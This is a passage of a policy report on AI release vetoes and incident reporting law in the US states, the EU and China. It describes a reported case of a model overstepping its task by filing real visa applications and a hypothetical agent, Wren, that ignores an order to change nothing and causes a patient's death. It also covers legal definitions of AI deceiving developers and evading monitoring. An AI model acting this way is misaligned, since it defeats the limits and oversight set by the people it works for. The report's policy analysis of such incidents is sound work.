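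SB 27, a companion bill from State Senator Josh Becker, would control the pace of development. Companies would report each month how they divide their computing power among research, serving customers and reducing risk. The Office of Emergency Services could cap the share that goes to frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. Mowshowitz endorses both bills but writes that he would not have endorsed something like SB 27 a year earlier, because he would have feared that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

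A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before federal evaluators have working methods, neither system would apply for a time. Congress could avoid this by leaving each state requirement in force until its federal replacement is ready.

### The case against a veto

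The most common objection is that reviews delay releases. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, argued that the administration's restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory. OpenAI also said that government control over early access should not become the long-term default. But the delays so far have been short, at 18 days for Anthropic's models and 12 days between GPT-5.6's limited preview and its clearance. OpenAI later chose to slow the release of GPT-6 Astra by up to four weeks. A delay can also be useful, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can go first to the people who repair them.

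An unlimited delay would be much worse. OpenAI's deadline prevents that, but it also allows a model to be released without review whenever the evaluators are too busy. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released four models a year and one team needed 30 days per review, the team could review 12 of the 20, and the other eight would be released unchecked. A better rule would let the reviewer extend the deadline once, for a fixed period and with written reasons, and would fund enough teams to make extensions rare.

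Money alone won't give a regulator the skill to test models, because, as Khan notes, there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or self-improvement. Yet the government has some advantages over the companies, such as classified intelligence and expertise in weapons, and the UK AI Security Institute has already shown that a public body can find worrying behaviour. A failed test is also stronger evidence than a passed one, so a regulator with imperfect tests can justify blocking a model that fails long before it can certify one as safe.

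The reviewer might also come to serve the interests of the companies it reviews. AEI warns that licensing could protect established companies from new ones. Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions in the California bills fall on the frontier companies, which would put them at a disadvantage. He is right about a start-up that stays small, but one that crosses the threshold has to pay for the same reviews as OpenAI with far less revenue.

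Capture can also happen through shared expertise. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which then crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI has an even smaller pool of experts. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues disclose that, of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California office that receives companies' reports. These moves are not improper, but they show how few experts without industry ties a regulator can hire.

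The best protection is to stop companies from choosing or directly paying their reviewers. AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators, while OpenAI's blueprint would let each developer hire its own auditor. From January 2027, New York will charge large developers a share of its oversight office's costs, so the industry can fund a review without running it. Hassabis's standards body would also need to keep industry funding separate from control of the reviews.

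Political misuse is the most serious objection, because the events of June made it concrete. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model is allowed to tell people. Conner imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the Democrats. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the order against Fable had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude than with the model. Conner allows that the action may have been legitimate, but outsiders can't tell because there is no published standard.

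This is a strong argument against secret discretion, but a weak one for having no law. The administration made Anthropic withdraw its models without any statute on AI releases, so refusing to write one would not remove that power. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. That seems a better balance than Anthropic's draft bill. If a model failed a published test, an authority could suspend it immediately for a few weeks, but would have to convince a judge to extend the suspension. A vindictive president could still misuse those weeks, but would have to give reasons publicly and soon defend them in court.

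A country's veto does not cover models that companies release elsewhere. If the US government blocks an American model and a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equally capable one, users can download that one instead. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work against published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

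A review still has value while the leading models come from a few American companies, because a new danger is likely to appear in their models first. Blocking such a model, even for a few months, gives hospitals and software companies time to prepare before other developers catch up. A country can also apply its rules to foreign companies that want customers there, as the EU does, and to cloud services that run downloaded models for businesses. None of this would stop a determined criminal who has the weights and enough hardware to run them. Only an agreement between the countries where developers train the strongest models could prevent the release of those weights.

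## What can incident reporting add, and how should it be designed?

Incident reports can reveal failures that a review before release missed, but they prevent further harm only if somebody finds the cause, fixes it and warns others. Experience in older industries suggests that companies should have to report a short list of serious events, and that people who volunteer information about near misses should be protected. The worst cases also need investigators who don't work for the company.

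### How one wrong dose becomes a new test

The wrong dose that Wren gave a man's daughter, forty messages into a conversation, can help protect other patients if seven things happen:

1. Someone notices the overdose and connects it with Wren (detection).
2. The company or the hospital tells an authority (report).
3. The authority's staff recognise that the case is urgent (triage).
4. Investigators work out why Wren got the dose wrong (investigation).
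5. The company repairs the fault (correction).
6. Other developers hear about it (shared lesson).
7. Testers add conversations like hers to their tests (new test scenario).

Incidents are hard to detect because the evidence is scattered. The doctor treating the overdose may not know that a chatbot was involved, and Wren's maker may not know that anyone got hurt. If the daughter used a pharmacy's app built on Wren, the pharmacy has some of the evidence too. Sidhu and colleagues add that automated monitors can raise more alerts than staff can easily check. AI incidents therefore come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts.

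People who notice a problem rarely tell an authority. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers who had reported problems with products told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency only 10%. An authority that relies on reports from the public will miss most events unless companies have to pass on what their customers tell them.

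When a report arrives, the authority's staff have no common scale for judging how serious an AI incident is. Investigators then need to know which model gave the answer and what the user typed, but The Future Society found that they often can't tell which system was responsible or how someone had modified it. Complete logs would help, but would also contain private conversations about people's health.

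Finding the cause of an incident doesn't guarantee a fix. The Future Society warns that reporting rules without enforcement "document incidents faster without preventing them". Even a willing developer may struggle, because a language model's errors are probabilistic, and retraining may make the wrong dose less common without eliminating it. The company can also keep what it learns to itself. Wei and Heim describe how manufacturers in other industries have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep defects out of public view. If Wren's maker reveals only that its chatbot gave bad medical advice, nobody else can recreate the forty-message conversation as a test.

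Small weaknesses add up over seven steps. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven succeed only 0.9^7, or 48%, of the time. At 80% each, the figure falls to 21%. Common faults are more likely to be caught because they cause more incidents. If a fault causes ten incidents and each has a 21% chance of completing all seven steps, the chance that at least one does is about 90%. (This assumes the ten are independent, but a company that hides one may hide them all.) Even a system that misses most incidents should therefore catch common faults eventually. It is much less reliable for a rare fault whose first visible result is a disaster.

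### Pilots who report their own mistakes

American aviation has the best-known system for collecting reports of near misses. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude and corrects the error in time can describe it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, removes identifying details and publishes many of the accounts. *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, puts the volume at more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and more than 2.3 million in total.

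AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts that the FAA asked NASA to run the system because it recognised that pilots would not trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them. The FAA also offers a safe harbour to pilots who report their mistakes, with limits that make it hard to abuse. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists some of them: the pilot must have sent the report within 10 days, and the FAA must not have found another violation in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations don't qualify.

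The reports have weaknesses as evidence. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify them. Because filing is voluntary, a rise in reported near collisions could mean that more occurred or only that pilots became more willing to report them. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter aviation, similarly concluded that data from its own voluntary programme show where risk is greatest but not how much it has changed. Staffing can also fail to keep up with the number of reports. Linda Connell, a former director of NASA's system, told InvestigateWest that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days. She said funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept breaking records.

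Copying the system has proved difficult. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined the railway version, which NASA also runs, according to Wei and Heim, and some later left. AI developers might be just as reluctant, since they compete closely and guard information about their models. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on trade unions, which barely exist in AI.

When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates to find the cause rather than punish anyone. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, note that flight recorders and sensors give its investigators technical evidence. They suggest AI systems need something similar, such as a snapshot of the model's technical data at the time of an incident. The NTSB can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, so regulators have to turn them into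 rules.

### What device makers and hospitals report

Reporting of medical device failures depends heavily on legal duty. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report certain device failures, and accepts voluntary reports from doctors and patients. According to a 2015 analysis that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers filed an estimated 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database under this requirement. But a manufacturer can report only the failures it hears about, and it has an interest in concluding that the device wasn't to blame.

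People under-report to voluntary systems even when those systems protect them, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues. Hospital errors give an idea of the scale. New York hospitals must report harmful events to the state, and reported 11,028 between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 voluntary reports from New York, as Dixon and Frase note. The commission collects only the most severe events, which probably explains part of this 63-fold gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

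It is harder to show that the reports made patients safer. New York used its data to write new procedures against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, and these errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With so few cases, the drop could easily be due to chance. Cybersecurity offers better evidence. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. The companies may have improved their security to avoid having to report breaches. If so, a reporting duty can prevent some harm even if nobody learns from the reports.

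### Why raw counts mislead

In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver-assistance systems. The agency recorded 522 crashes between July 2021 and May 2023. Between 2016 and 2021, it had investigated only 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance. Dixon and Frase think the order probably contributed to the increase. More of these cars were also on the road, so the agency would need to know how far they had driven to tell whether they had become more dangerous.

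AI has the same problem. Suppose Wren's maker files 20 reports of wrong doses from 1 million medical conversations, while a rival files 100 from 10 million. The rival has five times as many reports but half the rate, at 10 per million instead of 20. Even the rate can mislead, because companies don't catch all their failures:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

If Wren's maker catches half of its failures and the rival catches a tenth, the true failure rates are 40 and 100 per million, and Wren is the safer product. Ranking companies by reported failures would penalize the one that searched harder. An authority therefore needs usage figures from every company and some check on how each one searches for failures. Gailmard and colleagues list missing usage data, including how often people enter each type of prompt, among the unsolved problems for AI reporting.

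California requires companies testing driverless cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these records to check the AI Incident Database, which depends largely on press coverage. The monthly counts from the two sources were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. In more than half of the months compared, the database had no driverless-car incidents, although California received at least one collision report every month.

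The researchers also borrowed a method from public health agencies, which often can't count every case of a disease and instead judge which phase an outbreak has reached. The AI version has six phases, from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare cases under effective control. When the researchers assigned phases by formula, the database and the California records agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

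The number of driverless-car incidents stayed flat between December 2020 and November 2024, but incidents per mile appeared to fall. If the rate had no real trend, chance would still produce an apparent trend at least this strong about 27% of the time, so the data are consistent with the cars becoming safer but don't establish it.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that human experts should decide the phase, using incident data and their own knowledge of the technology. The researchers demonstrated this by reading the database's entries to identify when Waymo and Cruise, two driverless-car companies, began to have incidents in California and when Cruise left the market. The approach makes sense, but the researchers already had the state's records, so a better trial would use experts who hadn't seen them.

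Nobody counts uses of deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images or recordings. The researchers instead used the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and adjusted for public attention using Google searches. On this measure, deepfake incidents rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed higher. Software popularity is a poor substitute for the number of deepfakes people make, so this rise is a reason to investigate rather than an estimate of risk.

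A public database is still useful for purposes that don't depend on failure rates, such as finding new test scenarios. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents by October 2025, and each is evidence that a certain kind of failure can happen. Testers can try to reproduce a failure without knowing how common it is.

### What companies should have to report

Compulsory reporting suits serious harm, which companies have the most reason to hide and which is rare enough for officials to examine case by case. Voluntary reporting suits near misses, because often only the people involved know about them. Gailmard and colleagues recommend this division. They would start with a narrow set of severe events and widen that set as the authority gains experience. Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), propose a similar hybrid and add a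 channel for the public.

Researchers differ more on who should collect the reports. Gailmard and colleagues would use existing systems where possible, so that a report about a faulty AI medical device would go to the FDA. Dixon and Frase worry that separate agencies would collect data that nobody could combine, and want a common set of minimum requirements. There is precedent for their concern in US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. General-purpose chatbots also don't fall under any one agency. A single office could take every report and forward it to the right specialists, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does with chemical spills and railway accidents.

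The case for including near misses is largely that they offer far more opportunities to learn than disasters do. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, which means more than 80 harmless incidents for every one with major harm. If 80 near misses share a cause with one future disaster, and each has a 5% chance of reaching someone who acts on it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^80, or about 98%. The real figure would be lower if the same obstacle blocked many of the reports.

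Vague wording lets companies avoid reporting, whatever the list includes. When NHTSA's requirements on defect documents were unclear, some carmakers denied that faults existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same faults. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not disclose them even when thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

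### Using the developer's own safety argument

Basing the definition of an incident on what the developer promised could make it clearer. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes requiring developers to write a safety argument before releasing a frontier model, with specific claims about what the model can't do and evidence for each. An incident would then be any event that weakens one of those claims.

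For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help someone who has technical skills but no cybersecurity expertise to intercept and alter communications within critical infrastructure. After release, the company discovers that the model is coaching someone through such an attack on an electricity substation. This discovery puts the claim in serious doubt, so the company must tell the government within 24 hours, even if the attack fails.

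Nuclear plants already report on a similar basis. In 2024 an American plant had to notify its regulator because a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours. There was no sign of a meltdown, but the plant had lost one of its protections. Ortega argues that a safety argument would also be easier to apply than the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Staff responding to an attack on a water plant can check a written claim even if they have no idea what is plausible.

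One flaw in the proposal, which Ortega acknowledges, is that a developer that makes fewer claims will have fewer incidents to report. The suggested remedy is for the government to review each safety argument and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would bring back some of the vagueness, because people can disagree about what is unacceptable. It might be better for the authority to publish a list of specific claims and require every developer to make each one or explain why it can't.

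Ortega's plan covers only threats to national security, so it would not help the man who was hospitalized because of Wren. The same idea could apply to ordinary harm if companies' claims included numbers. Suppose Wren's maker claims that the model gives no more than 10 wrong doses per million medical conversations. A single wrong dose wouldn't contradict this, but 20 in the first million would, because a model that met the claim would give that many less than 1% of the time. The company would then have to report the pattern as well as any individual injury that the law covers.

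### Who should receive the reports and investigate

A regulator can act on a report immediately by demanding a repair or imposing a penalty, but this power discourages people from reporting more than they have to. Wei and Heim found that systems designed for both punishment and learning are rare because the two goals require opposite choices. They also note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make their own record look bad.

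It therefore makes sense to send compulsory reports to a regulator and voluntary ones to a body that can't punish anyone. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could collect the voluntary reports, as NASA does in aviation, since it has technical expertise and no power to fine developers. But it might be reluctant to publish findings that upset the companies whose voluntary cooperation it depends on.

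The company's own engineers should begin the investigation, because they know the system and can stop the harm fastest. They shouldn't make the final judgment on a death or a major security failure, because their employer may be at fault. Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency modelled on the NTSB for these cases. Companies might cooperate more than one would expect, since transport companies take part in NTSB investigations partly to gain access to what the agency learns.

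Ortega would go further and let a government agency require every relevant developer to fix a weakness found at one of them. This would address unenforced recommendations, and it suits AI because different companies' models often share a fault. Nuclear regulators have this kind of power, though they haven't always used it quickly. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, new fire-safety rules took until 1980. An AI agency would need to issue temporary instructions within days and settle the permanent rule later.

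### Self-incrimination, secrets and overload

Companies fear that an injured person's lawyer will use a detailed, honest incident report as evidence against them. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) gives this fear as a main reason why companies have shared so few incidents in the eight years since work began on the AI Incident Database. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending, which must have increased that fear. Some firms respond to legal risk by writing less down, which leaves investigators with less evidence.

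Aviation's safe harbour would solve only part of this problem for AI. It protects individual pilots from their regulator, but an AI company may worry more about lawsuits from its users. One compromise would keep the report out of court but leave the underlying evidence available. The man in hospital could still obtain his daughter's conversation with Wren and sue, but his lawyers couldn't use the company's candid analysis of its mistake. In a survey of physicians that Wei and Heim cite, 72% said they would be more likely to report incidents if they had this kind of protection.

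The protection should have limits like those in aviation. Gailmard and colleagues would offer it only for prompt, open reports where there was no wilful negligence or misconduct. An authority could also set a higher penalty for hiding an incident than for having one, and require companies to keep the relevant logs. Individual engineers, the closest equivalent to pilots, need separate protection because they may want to report a near miss that their employer would rather not disclose.

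McGregor suggests that companies have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. This could improve a company's own product, but it wouldn't warn anyone else, so it can't replace reports to an outside body.

Leaks are a more serious concern in AI than in most industries because a full report may contain instructions for causing harm. If Wren gave out a poison recipe after a certain sequence of prompts, publishing the sequence would help poisoners. Cybersecurity researchers routinely face this problem, and they usually give the software's maker time to fix a flaw before they publish it. An AI authority could likewise keep the full report confidential, warn other developers privately, and publish a summary once they had protected their models. The summary can also leave out trade secrets. But secrecy should not cover the whole report,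 and it doesn't have to. All 11 American systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared give the public at least some access, even if only to anonymised reports or totals.

The strongest objection to reporting every near miss is that there would be too many reports to handle. If Wren had 100 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 was a near miss, it would produce about 30,000 a month, three times what NASA's system receives from all of American aviation. No agency could investigate each one. Companies could instead send monthly totals for each type of near miss, along with usage figures and a few full examples. The totals would also reveal harms that seem trivial in a single case but are serious when added together. Language models can do some of the sorting if people check a sample of the results. Abraham and colleagues used one to sort the incidents in their study.

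A new authority would have to begin with a manageable set of incidents. McGregor recommends starting with security incidents, because governments have long experience of collecting reports on them and companies object less. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of incidents and establish a path to federal reporting. Starting with security alone would be easier politically, but it would miss cases where a chatbot injures someone and no attacker is involved. Deaths and hospital admissions are also fairly easy to define, so the first list could include them too.

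## What must AI companies report today, to whom and how fast?

The United States has no general federal law on reporting AI incidents, and its laws on the most capable models start with a short list of what must be reported. In California, a single death is usually reportable only if someone stole or tampered with a model's weights, or if the model got out of control. The European Union counts any death that an AI system causes, even indirectly, but requires only certain companies to report it.

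Illinois passed the newest of the three state laws in July 2026 and took most of it from California's and New York's laws, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The table gives the main terms of the state and European duties.

| Rule | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Secrecy | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
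| California's SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers with a model developed, deployed or operating in the state | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Department of Financial Services; for urgent cases, as in California | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only |
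| Illinois's SB 315 (mostly from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency agency and attorney general; for urgent cases, as in California | Latham & Watkins mention no exemption | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect confidential information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
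| EU AI Act, Article 73 (little effect before December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers | Officials must protect confidential information | Administrative fines |

### California's four events

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives four definitions of a critical safety incident, and the details exclude a good deal:

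- **"Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights"**, if it results in death or bodily injury. A thief could copy Wren's weights and sell them to a hostile government, and the company would have nothing to report under this heading until somebody got hurt.
- **"Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."** Suppose an attack that could have killed 500 people kills three, far below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The company could argue that no catastrophe materialised, and the state could reply that three deaths are harm resulting from the risk. The text supports either reading.
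- **"Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury."** Even a minor injury is enough, but the law never defines loss of control.
- **"Deceptive techniques against the frontier developer"** to get round its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The model has to deceive its developer, so deceiving a customer doesn't count.

A report must briefly describe the event and state its date, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The company may add to the report later but doesn't have to explain the cause. A two-paragraph report could therefore comply with the law and still be of little use to anyone who wants to write a new test.

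Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the penalty applies only to large ones. A developer with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would break the law but owe no penalty under it.

The reports are exempt from California's public-records law because the legislature thought they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep a working attack secret while companies repair their models, but a weak reason to hide a fault they fixed a year ago. Officials may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list doesn't include other developers, who may have the same fault in their own models.

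From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. This may be hard with so few companies. If one developer reports one incident in a year, the office can either leave out almost all the details or make the company easy to guess.

Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the office, although it has to review only the reports from developers. Employees who work on these risks can tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger before any incident occurs, and the law bars the developer from retaliating against them.

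### New York and Illinois give companies less time

New York copied California's four definitions and cut the normal deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, a less specific trigger that makes it easier for a slow internal inquiry to delay the deadline.

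New York opened a portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and they must register by 1 January. A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. The state's first yearly summary is due in 2028 and must include any changes to the act that officials recommend.

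People can't sue a company for breaking the RAISE Act, but they keep any rights they have under other laws. The Act also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. This matters for honest reporting, because a company that tells the state about a death can still blame someone else later, such as a hospital.

Most of the Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). On incidents, the two laws differ mainly in who receives the reports. Illinois requires developers to send each report to the state's emergency agency and to the attorney general, who alone can seek penalties. In New York, the financial regulator receives the report and must consider passing it on. The Illinois arrangement makes enforcement quicker, but a company's lawyers will probably edit a report more heavily if it goes straight to the official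 who can sue.

### Europe's two duties

A company's reporting duty under the EU's AI Act depends on what it supplies. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, such as Wren's maker. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, meaning AI used for purposes the Act treats as especially dangerous, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. If a software firm builds a triage system on Wren, the firm is responsible for the system and Wren's maker for the model, so one death could require both to report.

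Article 55 tells providers to report "without undue delay" and gives no number of days. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, argue that a duty with no stated period has no point at which a company can breach it. That goes a little too far, since a delay of six months would be hard to defend. But a company could plausibly defend two or three weeks, and the EU code exists partly to settle such arguments. Its signatories promise a first report within:

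- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The count of days starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This reporting is much more demanding than California's short statement because the company must also analyse the root cause.

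Article 73 sets similar deadlines for high-risk systems: two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as triage and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Schwab and colleagues count Article 73 as already in force, but it covers little until companies must treat their systems as high-risk. The amendment left Article 55 in place and requires some providers to report to the AI Office instead of through national authorities.

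European law covers far more ordinary harm than the American state laws do. But Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found no mechanism in either law for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, according to a summary by Schwab and colleagues. A thousand mild overdoses caused by Wren could therefore go unreported.

### What Washington has asked for

No federal statute generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters, September 2026). Older laws cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a security breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission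 can also pursue companies that mislead consumers about the safety of their products. But these laws may not apply when a developer discovers alarming behaviour in a test.

The White House began to ask for more in October 2026. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models, told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, found the real one online when the practice version failed to load. Over several months it filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then told developers to report any incident with their models immediately and to repair the damage fast. Days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other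 incidents.

"Immediately" is stricter than any state's wording, but no general statute backs it, so a company that waited a month would not clearly have broken any law. Companies might still report immediately, because the same administration had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

In the same week, three federal agencies published voluntary practices covering incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. The agencies were the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST, which sets technical standards. They define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instructions and that breaches its operator's limits or human oversight. The visa applications appear to fit this definition. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary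 cybersecurity incident. The agencies don't treat an outsider's hijacking of the agent by prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, because the outsider was trying to make the system misbehave.

A control incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also define near misses and provide channels for sharing them. They want developers to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. This is close to what the researchers in the previous section recommended, but it is voluntary, and the binding American rules are narrower.

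Federal guidance could still gain legal force through the states. Officials in California and New York can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as their state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and if it fails to meet that standard, it violates state law. The October practices probably don't qualify, because they offer a voluntary channel while the states require reports by a deadline, but a finished version of Michael's process might qualify.

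### China and twenty other jurisdictions

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content in its service to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, but they set no fixed deadline. Its general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025, are stricter. If an incident is serious enough, operators of critical information infrastructure must report it within one hour, and most other network operators within four. Under these rules, authorities could learn of a hospital outage quickly, but they might not learn of a model that deceived its developer without disrupting a network.

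Elsewhere, few developers have to report anything. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions with no domestic frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, India and Japan, and found that ten had no rule of their own requiring serious AI incidents to be reported. Outside the EU, none had a binding rule in force requiring providers of general-purpose models to report such incidents.

### A death in a hospital, and every deadline

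Suppose Wren, an AI agent, works for the IT department of a hospital in Albany, New York. The hospital has told it to read the server logs and change nothing. Wren tries to repair a fault anyway and shuts down the system that shows nurses which drugs each patient needs. A patient dies during the outage. At 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, Wren's maker, a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, learns that its model helped cause the death.

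The European deadlines are for the same events in Lyon and a company that has signed the EU code, and the Chinese deadline is for the same events in Shanghai. The table gives the latest time for a first report, in calendar days except where the rule uses business days.

| Latest time | Rule | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | White House demand | In any case, but without a general statute behind it |
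| Monday, 1 p.m. | China's cybersecurity rules | If the company operates the affected network and the outage is serious enough (10 a.m. for critical infrastructure) |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | 24-hour rule in all three states | If this is a critical safety incident and people are still in imminent danger |
| Wednesday 13 January | EU code, two days | If the outage was a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
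| Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. | New York and Illinois, 72 hours | If this is a critical safety incident |
| Friday 15 January | Federal securities rules | If the company's shares are public and it decides on Monday that this is a material cybersecurity incident |
| Saturday 16 January | EU code, five days | If this was a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Thursday 21 January | EU code, ten days | Because a person died |
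| Tuesday 26 January | California, 15 days | If this is a critical safety incident |

The European duty to report a death is the clearest of these. It applies whether Wren disobeyed the hospital or made a mistake, and a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to trigger it. It is less clear whether the two-day limit applies. If the hospital restored the system by the evening, the disruption was serious but hardly irreversible. If the outage destroyed patients' records, the company should assume that it has until Wednesday. Article 73 would not apply in January 2027, and an agent that maintains servers might not count as high-risk even after the postponed rules take effect.

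In the three American states, whether the company must report depends almost entirely on whether it lost control of Wren. Wren ignored an explicit limit, and the definition of catastrophic risk in the same laws refers to a model that evades the control of its developer "or user", which suggests that the hospital's control matters too. California also tells courts to interpret SB 53 liberally, in line with its purposes. The company's lawyers could argue that it didn't lose control, since the hospital could have switched the agent off at any time and a single unauthorised repair is just a malfunction. The laws are probably better read as requiring a report, but no court appears to have settled the point.

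Small changes to the story would change the answer. If a criminal had used Wren to write the software that shut down the hospital, Wren would have done what its user asked, so nobody would have lost control of it. If a technician had typed in a faulty command that Wren suggested, that would be an ordinary error. Neither death would likely count in Albany, although both could be reportable in Lyon. If Wren had lied to the hospital about what it had done, that wouldn't meet California's test for deception, because the hospital isn't Wren's developer.

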